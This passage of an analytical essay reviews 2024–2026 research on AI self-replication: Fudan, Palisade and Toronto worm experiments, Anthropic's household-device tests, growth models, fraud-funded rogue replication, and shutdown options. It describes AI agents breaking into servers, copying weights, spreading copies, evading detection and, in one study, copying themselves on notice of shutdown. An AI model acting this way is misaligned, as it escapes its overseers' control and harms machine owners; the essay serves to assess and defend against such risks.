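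Pan and colleagues' results looked very different from those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on related tasks and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' harnesses did not bring out the models' full ability. Their own harness prompted the model to state what it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead. Their explanation may well be right, but the companies had published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check it. The tasks also differed, since the companies asked a model to install a model other than itself, sometimes on a server it first had to rent.

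### Whether the agents crossed a red line

The title of the 2024 study claims that AI systems have already crossed the red line on self-replication. Whether they have depends on which red line is meant, because the proposed rules differ. Pan and colleagues cite a statement by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and others that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Read literally, this rules out the ability itself, and the Fudan agents were at least able to copy themselves. But if the rule only forbids replicating without permission, the agents did not break it, because the researchers had told them to replicate. They also fell short of ARA, because the researchers provided the machine.

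Critics find the result much less dramatic than the title. The agents were following instructions. They had direct access to the place where the copy would run, and their folders contained ready-made scripts for starting the model and the harness. Ordinary software has also copied itself for decades. O'Reilly made this point about malware when speaking to reporters about the later experiments by Air and colleagues.

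The objection about instructions is correct, but it concerns propensity, and these trials measured capability. Pan and colleagues tried to go beyond capability in 2025. They asked an agent to keep its system running through an upgrade and left it a notice that the old version would be shut down permanently. The agent copied itself to a new server. This is weak evidence because they give no success rate and an instruction to keep a system running is close to a request for a backup. The Shanghai load test, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, is better evidence about propensity because its instructions did not mention copying and it covered many more trials.

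Direct access is a more serious limitation of the Fudan trials than the ready-made scripts. The trials did not test how an AI system would get onto the next machine, which is essential to knowing whether it could spread in the real world. The scripts matter less because an agent running on open weights must have been started by some software, which it could often find and reuse.

The best reply Pan and colleagues have to the comparison with ordinary software is that the Fudan agents had to work out the steps themselves, whereas a conventional worm follows steps its author wrote in advance. One agent began with a vague three-part plan and filled in the details as it explored the machine. Another tried to check whether a connection was free and found that none of the three usual tools was installed. It wrote its own replacement, which took about seven rounds to get working, and needed only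 two rounds when the same problem came up again. The Mistral Large agent eventually found the command to start its model by guessing, reading the error messages and searching the files. In the 2025 study, the more capable agents overcame around 90% of the obstacles they met.

A worm with a fixed list of steps would have stopped at the first missing tool unless its author had foreseen the problem. That difference is real but so far modest, because missing packages and wrong file paths are everyday problems for anyone who runs servers, the error messages usually give a strong hint, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. The trials are good evidence that fairly small models from 2024 could install themselves on a cooperative machine, but they did not test, and so do not support, the study's warning that AI systems would "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings".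 The title of the 2025 study drops the claim about a red line, although the text still uses the term.

In the 2025 Fudan study, the container for the copy also came with expensive hardware, an Nvidia A800 processor built for data centres. Few machines have anything comparable, which limits where a copy could run, but that limit may not last. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reported in October 2026 that, judging by Anthropic's experiments, small models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Such a model would have to be far smaller than any that succeeded at Fudan, but it could run on vastly more machines.

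## Reaching machines the system was not given

The Fudan researchers gave their agents the second machine or its login details, so the agents never had to break into anything. An AI system spreading by itself would soon run out of machines like that. To keep spreading, the system and each of its copies would need a way into computers that nobody had given them.

To spread to a new machine, the system has to find one that it can reach over a network and that is powerful enough to run the model, then gain enough control of it to install software. It could in principle rent a server, but that takes money, and the models in AISI's RepliBench tests failed the identity checks that financial services use. Otherwise it has to break in, using a stolen password or a flaw in the machine's software.

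A copy that responds to requests counts as successful self-replication, but the spread ends there if the copy only waits for requests. For the spread to continue, the parent has to pass on the aim along with the files and set the new agent to work, and the new agent needs a fair chance of succeeding too. The probabilities of success multiply along a chain of copies, as they do across the stages of a single copy, so a system that can fail and try again unnoticed is much more likely to spread than one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

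Three studies from 2026 tested whether AI systems can get onto new machines and keep going. In all three, the researchers told the system to spread, so the results don't show whether a system would try this unprompted.

### Breaking into a server

In the May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, each agent started in one container and had to take over another, which ran a small web application with one deliberate weakness. Nobody told the agent what the weakness was. Once in control, it had to install a complete model and harness, and the researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table shows the results for ten models against the same target.

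| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
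| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Success rates rose steeply from one generation of closed models to the next. Excluding refusals, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third. Claude Opus 4.6 had only 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, but even 65% is far above the rates of the two earlier Claude models.

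The Claude models improved mainly at the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight, and only two of its copies answered. Claude Opus 4.5 moved the weights across in 32 of 37 runs and ended up with six working copies. The test was too easy to show whether the newer Claude models are better at breaking in, because the oldest one got in every time.

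Leaving out refusals also affects how the models compare. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, matches GPT-5.4, because both succeeded in 33% of the runs they did not refuse. Across all runs, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% and the Qwen model in 27%. Their tasks also differed. GPT-5.4 had to install Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to copy its own, much smaller file. GPT-5.4 did everything in one session, whereas the Qwen models handed over to a second agent after the break-in. The matching percentages are therefore poor evidence that the small open model has caught up. The more worrying result is that the small model left behind a complete and independent copy of itself, which none of the closed models could do.

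The researchers next tested whether copies could make further copies. In most of these runs, they helped with the handover by saving the state of a machine that an agent had set up, loading it as a new starting point and launching an agent on it against a target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. At those rates, with one attempt at each target, a complete chain would occur about once in 900 tries. The decline may not mean that the copies were worse than the original, since the targets also differed. In a stricter version, the agent itself had to launch the next agent on the new copy, and Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in two of 32 runs.

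In the final demonstration, the researchers set up four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second server, installed itself, passed on the instruction and started the new copy. The new copy did the same to the third server, and the copy there then took over the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers ended the experiment there, although the last copy was working and could have attacked another target. This was full self-propagation, since complete copies made further complete copies, but a single successful chain doesn't establish how often this would happen.

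The researchers had also made it easy for the agents to move from one machine to the next. Each server had a single, easily exploited weakness and none of the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion alarms that a company would probably have. The applications kept login details in places where real ones rarely keep them. The agents did not have to search for their next target, because the researchers had configured each machine so that the same name always led to it.

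The size of the transfers is another problem for the attacker. O'Reilly, a security expert commenting on these experiments, expected 100 gigabytes moving through a company's network to be very conspicuous. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are larger than that.

Air and colleagues concede most of the points about weak targets. They reply that the same general kinds of weakness turn up regularly in real software, that AI systems are getting better at breaking in, and that their own contribution is the copying that follows. On detection, they point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models around. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security firm Mandiant puts the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. That comparison is too favorable to the AI system, because the ten days apply to intruders in general, most of whom do not move a hundred gigabytes and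 then run a graphics processor at full load.

Air and colleagues concede that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and they did not test whether an agent could overcome it. Few servers on the internet have suitable graphics processors, and fewer still are both reachable and insecure enough for current open-weight models to break into.

### Sharing one model between many machines

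An AI worm needs fewer powerful machines if most of its copies can use a model running elsewhere. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Toronto, tested such a worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built it around an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with such a processor, it installs the model there. On a weaker machine, it installs only its other software, which sends questions to an infected machine that has the model.

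The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, on which they had planted weaknesses common in real company networks. They did this 15 times, and each time left the worm alone for seven days. On average it took over 23.1 machines and put copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies making copies reached seven generations, and the average across the runs was about five. (The paper describes the machines taken over as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is what one gets by dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm found on average.)

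Not all of those copies are complete by the standard that Pan and colleagues set. A copy without its own model can do nothing that requires one after it loses its connection to a machine that has one, so 20.4 is a count of machines under the worm's control rather than of independent AI systems. Control is still what matters to the machines' owners. The design also makes the shortage of graphics processors much less of an obstacle, because the worm can reach further into a network through a camera or an office computer that could not run the model.

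Unlike the Morris worm, which used a few fixed attacks, the Toronto worm examined each machine, worked out an approach and tried another if that failed. It also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed only after the model's training ended. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm that can act within days of such a notice could move faster than most organisations install patches. This seems plausible. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, even though a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months.

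They also expect AI worms to make tailored attacks cheaper. Until now, tailoring a break-in to a particular machine has meant paying skilled people for their time, which tended to limit such attacks to valuable targets. Conventional worms could spread cheaply, but only to machines with the flaws their authors had planned for. An AI worm could tailor its attack to each machine as it spread, and because it would run on stolen computing power, each further infection would cost the attacker almost nothing.

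Earlier evaluators had judged models this small too weak for the task. Guan and colleagues think the models mostly lacked knowledge rather than the ability to make decisions, and that a harness can supply the missing knowledge when the model needs it. Pan and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for why their agents did better than the companies' own tests suggested. If both are right, a model's poor score in one harness is weak evidence that it would do badly in another.

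The planted weaknesses limit what the experiment can show about real networks. A well-maintained network might have far fewer of them, and the worm could run out of machines to infect. The worm also ran for seven days with no way of hiding and no instruction to cover its tracks, so a competent security team would have had a week to notice its fairly noisy activity. The researchers left out these stealth features to avoid helping criminals, who would have every motive to add them. The experiment is therefore not a fair estimate of how a real AI worm would do, and a real one could do better.

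For the same reason, Guan and colleagues have not published the worm's code or the details of its harness. The university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to apply for access. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the software written around it.

### Household devices

Televisions, cameras and kitchen appliances greatly outnumber servers with graphics processors, and many are badly protected. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published on 12 October 2026, describes the experiments behind Anthropic's warning that small models may soon replicate on such devices. Both authors work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

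The researchers first tested whether a small model could get inference running on hardware it had not seen before. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these ranged from small Nvidia boards to Apple computers and one of Google's AI processors.

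They also tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model at all. They divided a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights between 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model on its own. Together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of a word. At that speed, a 300-word reply would take more than 15 minutes.

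In the replication test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and placed an agent on one. The agent had to find the others, copy files to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence on its own, although models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps.

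GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than a copy of itself, and it ran on a separate server throughout. Its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte, at least 250 times the memory of one of the TV boxes. As with the closed models in the Palisade study, one AI system was installing another. The models that could carry out the whole process were far too large for the devices, and smaller models that came closer to fitting could not complete it.

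Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close. They project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with about 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. The projection uses a general index of AI ability, not a measure of replication. General ability predicted success only imperfectly in the Fudan experiments, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail at replication. A better model also wouldn't make the devices faster. Anthropic estimates that a model running on TV boxes would need more than a day, and perhaps several, to set up inference on a new device.

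Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers let small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Success at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This result was less publicised than some others but may matter more in the long run. The weights stayed the same, but the notes changed and later copies inherited them. The lineage therefore improved without further training, whereas Hintze had argued that a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve because nothing varies.

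Critics objected mainly that the experiments did not justify the warning. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told the agents to spread, and that the target devices required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said that it still failed to show what the headline claimed. In a post that appears in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, said he found the engineering interesting but saw no evidence yet of AI worms spreading in the real world. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He saw some "vendor exaggeration",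 according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that "self-replicating" describes this experiment. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), he says a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) would more likely put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm did something close to this with its weaker machines. Bailey also points out that Mirai, a botnet that took over cameras and routers in 2016, already ran on many kinds of device. People had to adapt its code for each new kind, which an AI system might do for them. He thinks this would change the economics of attacks without making new kinds of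 attack possible, and that Anthropic had not demonstrated it convincingly.

The Anthropic researchers had acknowledged the main limitations in their post. They describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success because getting into the devices was trivial, and they accept that the smallest model that can currently replicate is still larger than the largest that will fit on a device. They respond to the size problem by arguing that a device could download weights from a public site instead of from another infected device, and that many devices would not need to hold a model at all. Tom's Hardware answers that sending multi-gigabyte files to so many devices, and keeping a divided model's parts in contact, would still produce a lot of traffic and be very easy to detect.

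The critics are right that nobody has shown a small model spreading itself across household devices. Kurtzer's complaint that the researchers told the agents to spread is weaker, because a criminal releasing a worm would tell it to spread too. The objection about weak targets is also weaker here than it was for the Palisade study, because huge numbers of devices have very poor security, even if most are less open than the ones in the experiment. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that a conventional botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. Bailey expects even misbehaving agents to struggle against properly protected devices.

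Opinions on timing differ less than headlines suggest. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, and that Anthropic may know things he does not. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks it is reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents. But she cautions against treating the scenario as a forecast, since nobody yet knows how likely it is.

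### The record outside laboratories

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI system spreading copies of itself outside a laboratory. At the end of October, Bailey still spoke of self-replicating models as a future development. Air and colleagues write that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' scores on the relevant skills rose.

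However, AI systems have broken into real computers in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic later found a fourth case after its first three. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. All four of Anthropic's cases happened during tests that the same outside firm had built.

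In September the research laboratory Transluce reported that autonomous agents had tried to break into government websites in the United States and Canada. According to Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure*, the evidence pointed to agents developed by Google and OpenAI. The reported cases were all break-ins or attempted break-ins, and none involved an AI system installing its own weights on a machine it had taken over. They weaken the argument that agents can reach only the poorly defended targets researchers build for them, since some of the affected organisations were not part of any test.

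The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that no large outbreak has happened. A worm on thousands of machines would produce heavy network traffic, slow down devices and draw complaints from their owners, and security companies look for these signs. The lack of a case is much weaker evidence that no small group of copies exists, because three or four copies on rented servers would look much like any other customer's AI models. Anthropic could search its transcripts because its models run on systems it can monitor, but the developer of an open-weight model has no transcripts to search when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

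## Growth and shutdown

A handful of unapproved copies would matter little if they stayed a handful. Whether they multiply depends on how fast each copy makes new ones and how fast people remove them. If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after *t* days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where N₀ is the number at the start, b is the rate of copying and d is the rate of removal, both per day. The population grows exponentially if b is larger than d and dies away if it is smaller. With no removals it doubles at regular intervals, and b = ln 2 / doubling time.

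### How fast copies could multiply

Anthropic's work on cheap Android TV boxes gives a rough idea of the doubling time. The researchers measured how fast the boxes ran a model and how much text a model processes while setting up inference on an unfamiliar device. From this they estimated that one set-up would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, according to Tom's Hardware.

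The table assumes that each copy makes one new copy in that time and then starts on the next. Seventeen doublings turn one copy into 131,072.

| Set-up time | Growth per day without removals | Time from one copy to 131,072 | Daily removals needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (Qwen, fastest) | 81% | 20 days | 45% of copies |
| 51 hours (Qwen, slowest) | 39% | 36 days | 28% |
| 71 hours (Gemma, fastest) | 26% | 50 days | 21% |
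| 150 hours (Gemma, slowest) | 12% | 106 days | 10% |

In the 71-hour row, the doubling time is 2.96 days, so b is 0.234 per day. Growth stops when d also reaches 0.234 per day, which means about 21% of the copies (1 − e^(−0.234)) disappear each day.

Removing fewer than that still slows growth. If defenders removed 15% of the copies a day, the population that doubles every 71 hours would need about 164 days to reach 131,072, instead of 50. If they removed 30% a day, the population would shrink, but going from 131,072 copies back to one would take about 96 days. Defenders would have to keep finding 30% of the remaining copies each day, and the last ones would presumably be the best hidden.

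These figures are closer to a best case for the worm than to a forecast. They assume every attempt works, and if half fail, the doubling time roughly doubles. They also assume one set-up per new copy, but each copy of Gemma needs 15 boxes. If it had to set up each box from scratch, one doubling would take 44 to 94 days, and 17 doublings would take from two to more than four years. A model would probably reuse what it learned on the first box, so the actual doubling time should lie between the two estimates.

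Better hardware can make copying much faster. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, three successive copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or less than an hour each, on servers with data-centre processors. At one doubling an hour, 131,072 copies would take 17 hours, but the worm would need that many powerful, reachable and badly protected servers, which are scarce, while household devices are plentiful but slow. Good processors do not guarantee speed, though. The worm that Guan and colleagues built had graphics processors available, yet it spread at about the pace estimated for household devices. It reached about 20 further machines in a week, doubling about every 38 hours on average, on a network with only 33 machines. Conventional worms spread far faster than any of these. According to Tom's Hardware, one can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

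### Where growth levels off

No population grows exponentially for long, because the supply of targets is limited. Epidemiologists have a standard model for this, and *AgentWorm* (2026) applies it to malicious instructions that pass between existing AI agents. That is a different kind of spread from copying weights, but the mathematics is the same. A machine that somebody cleans goes back into the pool of possible victims and can catch the infection again. The outbreak then settles at a steady level, at which it occupies a share of the pool equal to

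1 − d/b

The projection covers 40,000 agents, with people clearing 5% of infections in each round of contact. For the most easily compromised model, the infection comes close to its steady level, which the formula puts at about 97% of the agents, within seven or eight rounds. In the TV-box example, with a 71-hour doubling time and defenders removing 10% of copies a day, the worm would settle at about 55% of the devices it could use and stay there as long as neither side changed its pace.

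To do better, defenders have to clean infected devices faster or repair the weakness that let the worm in, which shrinks the pool of devices it can infect. Such repairs are difficult on cheap devices. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, security expert Bruce Schneier says that owners can't patch some of them, such as a home router, and have to replace them.

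Removing copies early is much more effective than removing them late, partly because a small population can die out by chance. Under the usual assumptions, a line that starts from a single copy and would grow on average still has a probability d/b of dying out, where d is the removal rate and b is the copying rate. With the same 71-hour doubling time and 10% daily removals, that probability is 45%. If ten separate copies get started, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 1 in 3,000.

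The size of the population may also affect how well each agent does. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that break into computers to gain processing power, either alone or together. When they work alone, growth depends only on how capable each agent is. When they collaborate, their chance of success, p(N), rises with their number, N, and each success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent. Suppose κ is 0.5 and defenders remove 10% of the agents each round. The population then grows only if p(N) is above 20%. Ten agents might have a 5% chance of success and shrink in number, while a thousand equally capable agents might have a 40% chance and grow.

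If real agents behave like this, an outbreak could look harmless for a long time and then accelerate without any improvement in the model. Defenders could then make the population collapse by pushing it below the critical size, without having to find every copy. So far, this has been shown only in equations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pooled their discoveries, which makes the assumption plausible, but nobody can estimate a critical size from that incident.

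### What two million devices would amount to

Anthropic based its estimate of a large outbreak on Kimwolf, a conventional botnet that infected more than two million devices. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, almost exactly the number that 17 doublings would produce. The devices would have the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, an older Nvidia data-centre processor. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz, gives this computing power as an upper limit. The real figure would probably be lower because the 15 test boxes shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would spend longer waiting for data from one another.

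Starting from one agent, reaching two million devices would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days at the fastest set-up time of 28 hours. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting that many devices would take around 6,300 agent-years even at that speed. This is about right for the total work (two million times 28 hours is 56 million hours, or just under 6,400 years), but the number of agents sharing the work keeps doubling. The objection also combines the smaller model's set-up time with a fleet estimate for the larger one. For 133,000 copies of Gemma at 71 to 150 hours each, the total would be roughly 1,100 to 2,300 agent-years.

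Tom's Hardware also makes the more damaging criticism that all this effort produces so little computing power. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each processor, renting 40 H100s would cost about $700,000 a year. They would be in one place, they would not need 15 television boxes to coordinate on each word, and no householder could unplug them.

A fleet of hijacked devices can be dangerous even if each has hardly any computing power. In 2016, cameras and routers hijacked by Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that helps computers look up internet addresses, with so much traffic that Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites went offline for many users, according to Engadget. That kind of attack needs many connections but very little computation. Household devices are a poor choice for an AI system that can get money and needs computing power to do more reasoning or run more capable copies.

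### Paying for computing power

When AI copies run on rented computers, their growth depends on their income. If a copy costs *c* dollars a day to run and earns *m* dollars a day, its income can support *m*/*c* copies, including itself. The population can grow if this ratio is above one, but if it is below one, the population shrinks once any savings run out.

A self-propagating AI that earned its money honestly would struggle to keep its reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes, above one. Legal companies can run the same open-weight models and sell the same work, and competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. They also avoid the expense of hiding. Theft and fraud avoid much of this competition because they don't depend on winning customers.

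The most detailed analysis of this route is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes wrote for METR in November 2024. It estimates that AI agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured a large share of one type of fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments to the wrong account. Even $100 million would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, providing more than 140 times the computing power of the two-million-device fleet.

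They did not think the need to buy or rent processors would stop such agents either. Sellers' identity checks would get in the way, but the agents could probably get around them or use video game processors sold to the public. METR estimated that these made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference. After consulting specialists, the three concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of a scattered network of small computing sites. Overall, they found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth.

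*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a precedent for stealing on this scale: North Korea, which has taken billions by hacking and stealing cryptocurrency. But North Korea has a territory, a government and thousands of people to call on, so its success is fairly weak evidence of what software that depends on rented servers could do.

The METR estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI would capture "a large share" of the money made from fraud. Criminals already compete for that money, and banks and companies would presumably respond if losses jumped. There is also a limit to how much people can be tricked out of, so an AI population funded by fraud would level off, much as a worm does when it runs out of machines. Identity checks defeated the models in AISI's tests, but this is weak reassurance now because models have improved a great deal since.

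Even so, money seems the more worrying route to large amounts of computing power. A worm has to break into millions of household devices to get the equivalent of 40 good processors, while a system that stole a few million dollars once could rent far more than that for a year. However, the owner of each rented machine can end the contract, and each payment creates a record that investigators can follow.

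### Who could switch the copies off

A developer can stop agents that run on its own computers, though this takes some work because advanced systems run across many machines at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overhauled its response system and said that it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown makes sense when agents act faster than people can decide how to respond, but none of these measures can stop a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

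Shutting down those copies falls to whoever controls the machine or its connection. A cloud provider can close an AI system's account if it can tell which account that is. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and limit them to a short list of safe websites until the devices are clean. Engadget reports that providers used this strategy against Mirai "to great effect". Governments can also make infection harder. Britain, for example, now bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices.

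These ordinary measures could work fairly well against a model divided between many devices, because losing one device can disable the whole copy. If 2% of boxes drop out in a day, the chance that all 15 boxes in a group survive is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so about 26% of the copies lose a part. Defenders would need to disconnect only about 1.6% of the boxes a day to reach the 21% threshold in the 71-hour example. In the 150-hour example, about 0.7% a day would be enough. Some of these disconnections would happen anyway when owners unplug their televisions. A copy that kept spare boxes or quickly replaced lost ones would be much harder to stop this way, but a model that writes less than one word a second would struggle to replace them quickly.

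Police have broken up large botnets before, with mixed results. In January 2021, authorities in several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. In April they used that access to remove Emotet from infected computers, but it was back by November. GameOver Zeus, which had infected at least half a million computers, was harder to take down because its machines passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. In 2014 the FBI and its partners redirected the infected machines to servers they controlled, which cut off the botnet's operators. The creators of Mirai pleaded guilty in 2017, but its code had already been public for more than a year, and other criminals kept building botnets from it.

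The GameOver Zeus case suggests that a network without a centre can still be vulnerable. But all three botnets existed to carry out their operators' orders, which gave police a channel to seize and people to arrest. An AI worm might need neither operators nor a channel for their orders. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm spreads its reasoning ability across the infected machines, so removing any one of them does not halt it. However, most of its copies depend on the few machines that run a model, so defenders who found those machines first could disable many copies at once.

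The Business Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic expects replicating models to be hard to shut down because they have no central switch-off point. Defenders can't switch off the whole population at once, but they may still be able to reduce it, as they have done with conventional worms for decades. However, an AI worm that can look for another way in may keep b high after defenders patch the first flaw.

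Eradicating a self-propagating AI is much harder than controlling it. If the weights are public, somebody can restart the system after the last running copy is gone. A copy could also sit unused on a backup disk, where network monitoring would not detect it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a dangerous model small enough to run on a group of unmonitored computers. Once its weights were public, it might be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. If only a few people had the weights, authorities might be able to intervene, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

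### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an emergency in which all of this has failed. It examines measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumes an AI system that has spread or soon will spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers, and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. Such a system would be far more capable than any in the experiments so far.

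The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. But buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded places. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

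The electromagnetic pulse could easily do more harm than good. It might wreck the power grid and communications people would need to fight the AI system, while the system recovered from shielded machines or backups. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option at all, and that cutting power to the targets would probably be better if people know where they are.

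Shutting down the internet would at least be aimed at the right thing, since copies use it to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** The large networks at the core of the internet could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The United States would need control of nearly all of these networks at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad.
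- **Names.** Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States, so this is probably the easier target. Stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables land. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A full disconnection would involve more than 1,000 exchanges and some 600 cables, and private links and satellites would remain.

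All three would seriously harm people, because finance, public safety, traffic control and much of industry depend on the internet. They would also only contain the AI system, so people would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue system with other software. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but describes them as highly speculative. They would have one advantage over the rogue system, because they could use whole data centres while it had to look for machines to run on.

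The obvious drawback of a hunter program is that it also propagates itself. A built-in off switch would help people stop it afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use the switch. Tight limits on the hunter's independence might also leave it too weak to defeat the rogue system. Anyone who doubts that people can control the rogue system has reason to doubt that they can control the hunter, especially one built in a hurry.

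Vermeer is pessimistic about these measures, but he expects local steps, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, to be a critical part of any real response. He deliberately left those steps out of his analysis, which is better read as an argument against relying on a global shutdown. He recommends preventing the situation and agreeing with other countries beforehand on what each would do, because rapid local action in many places is likely to work better than one country acting alone.

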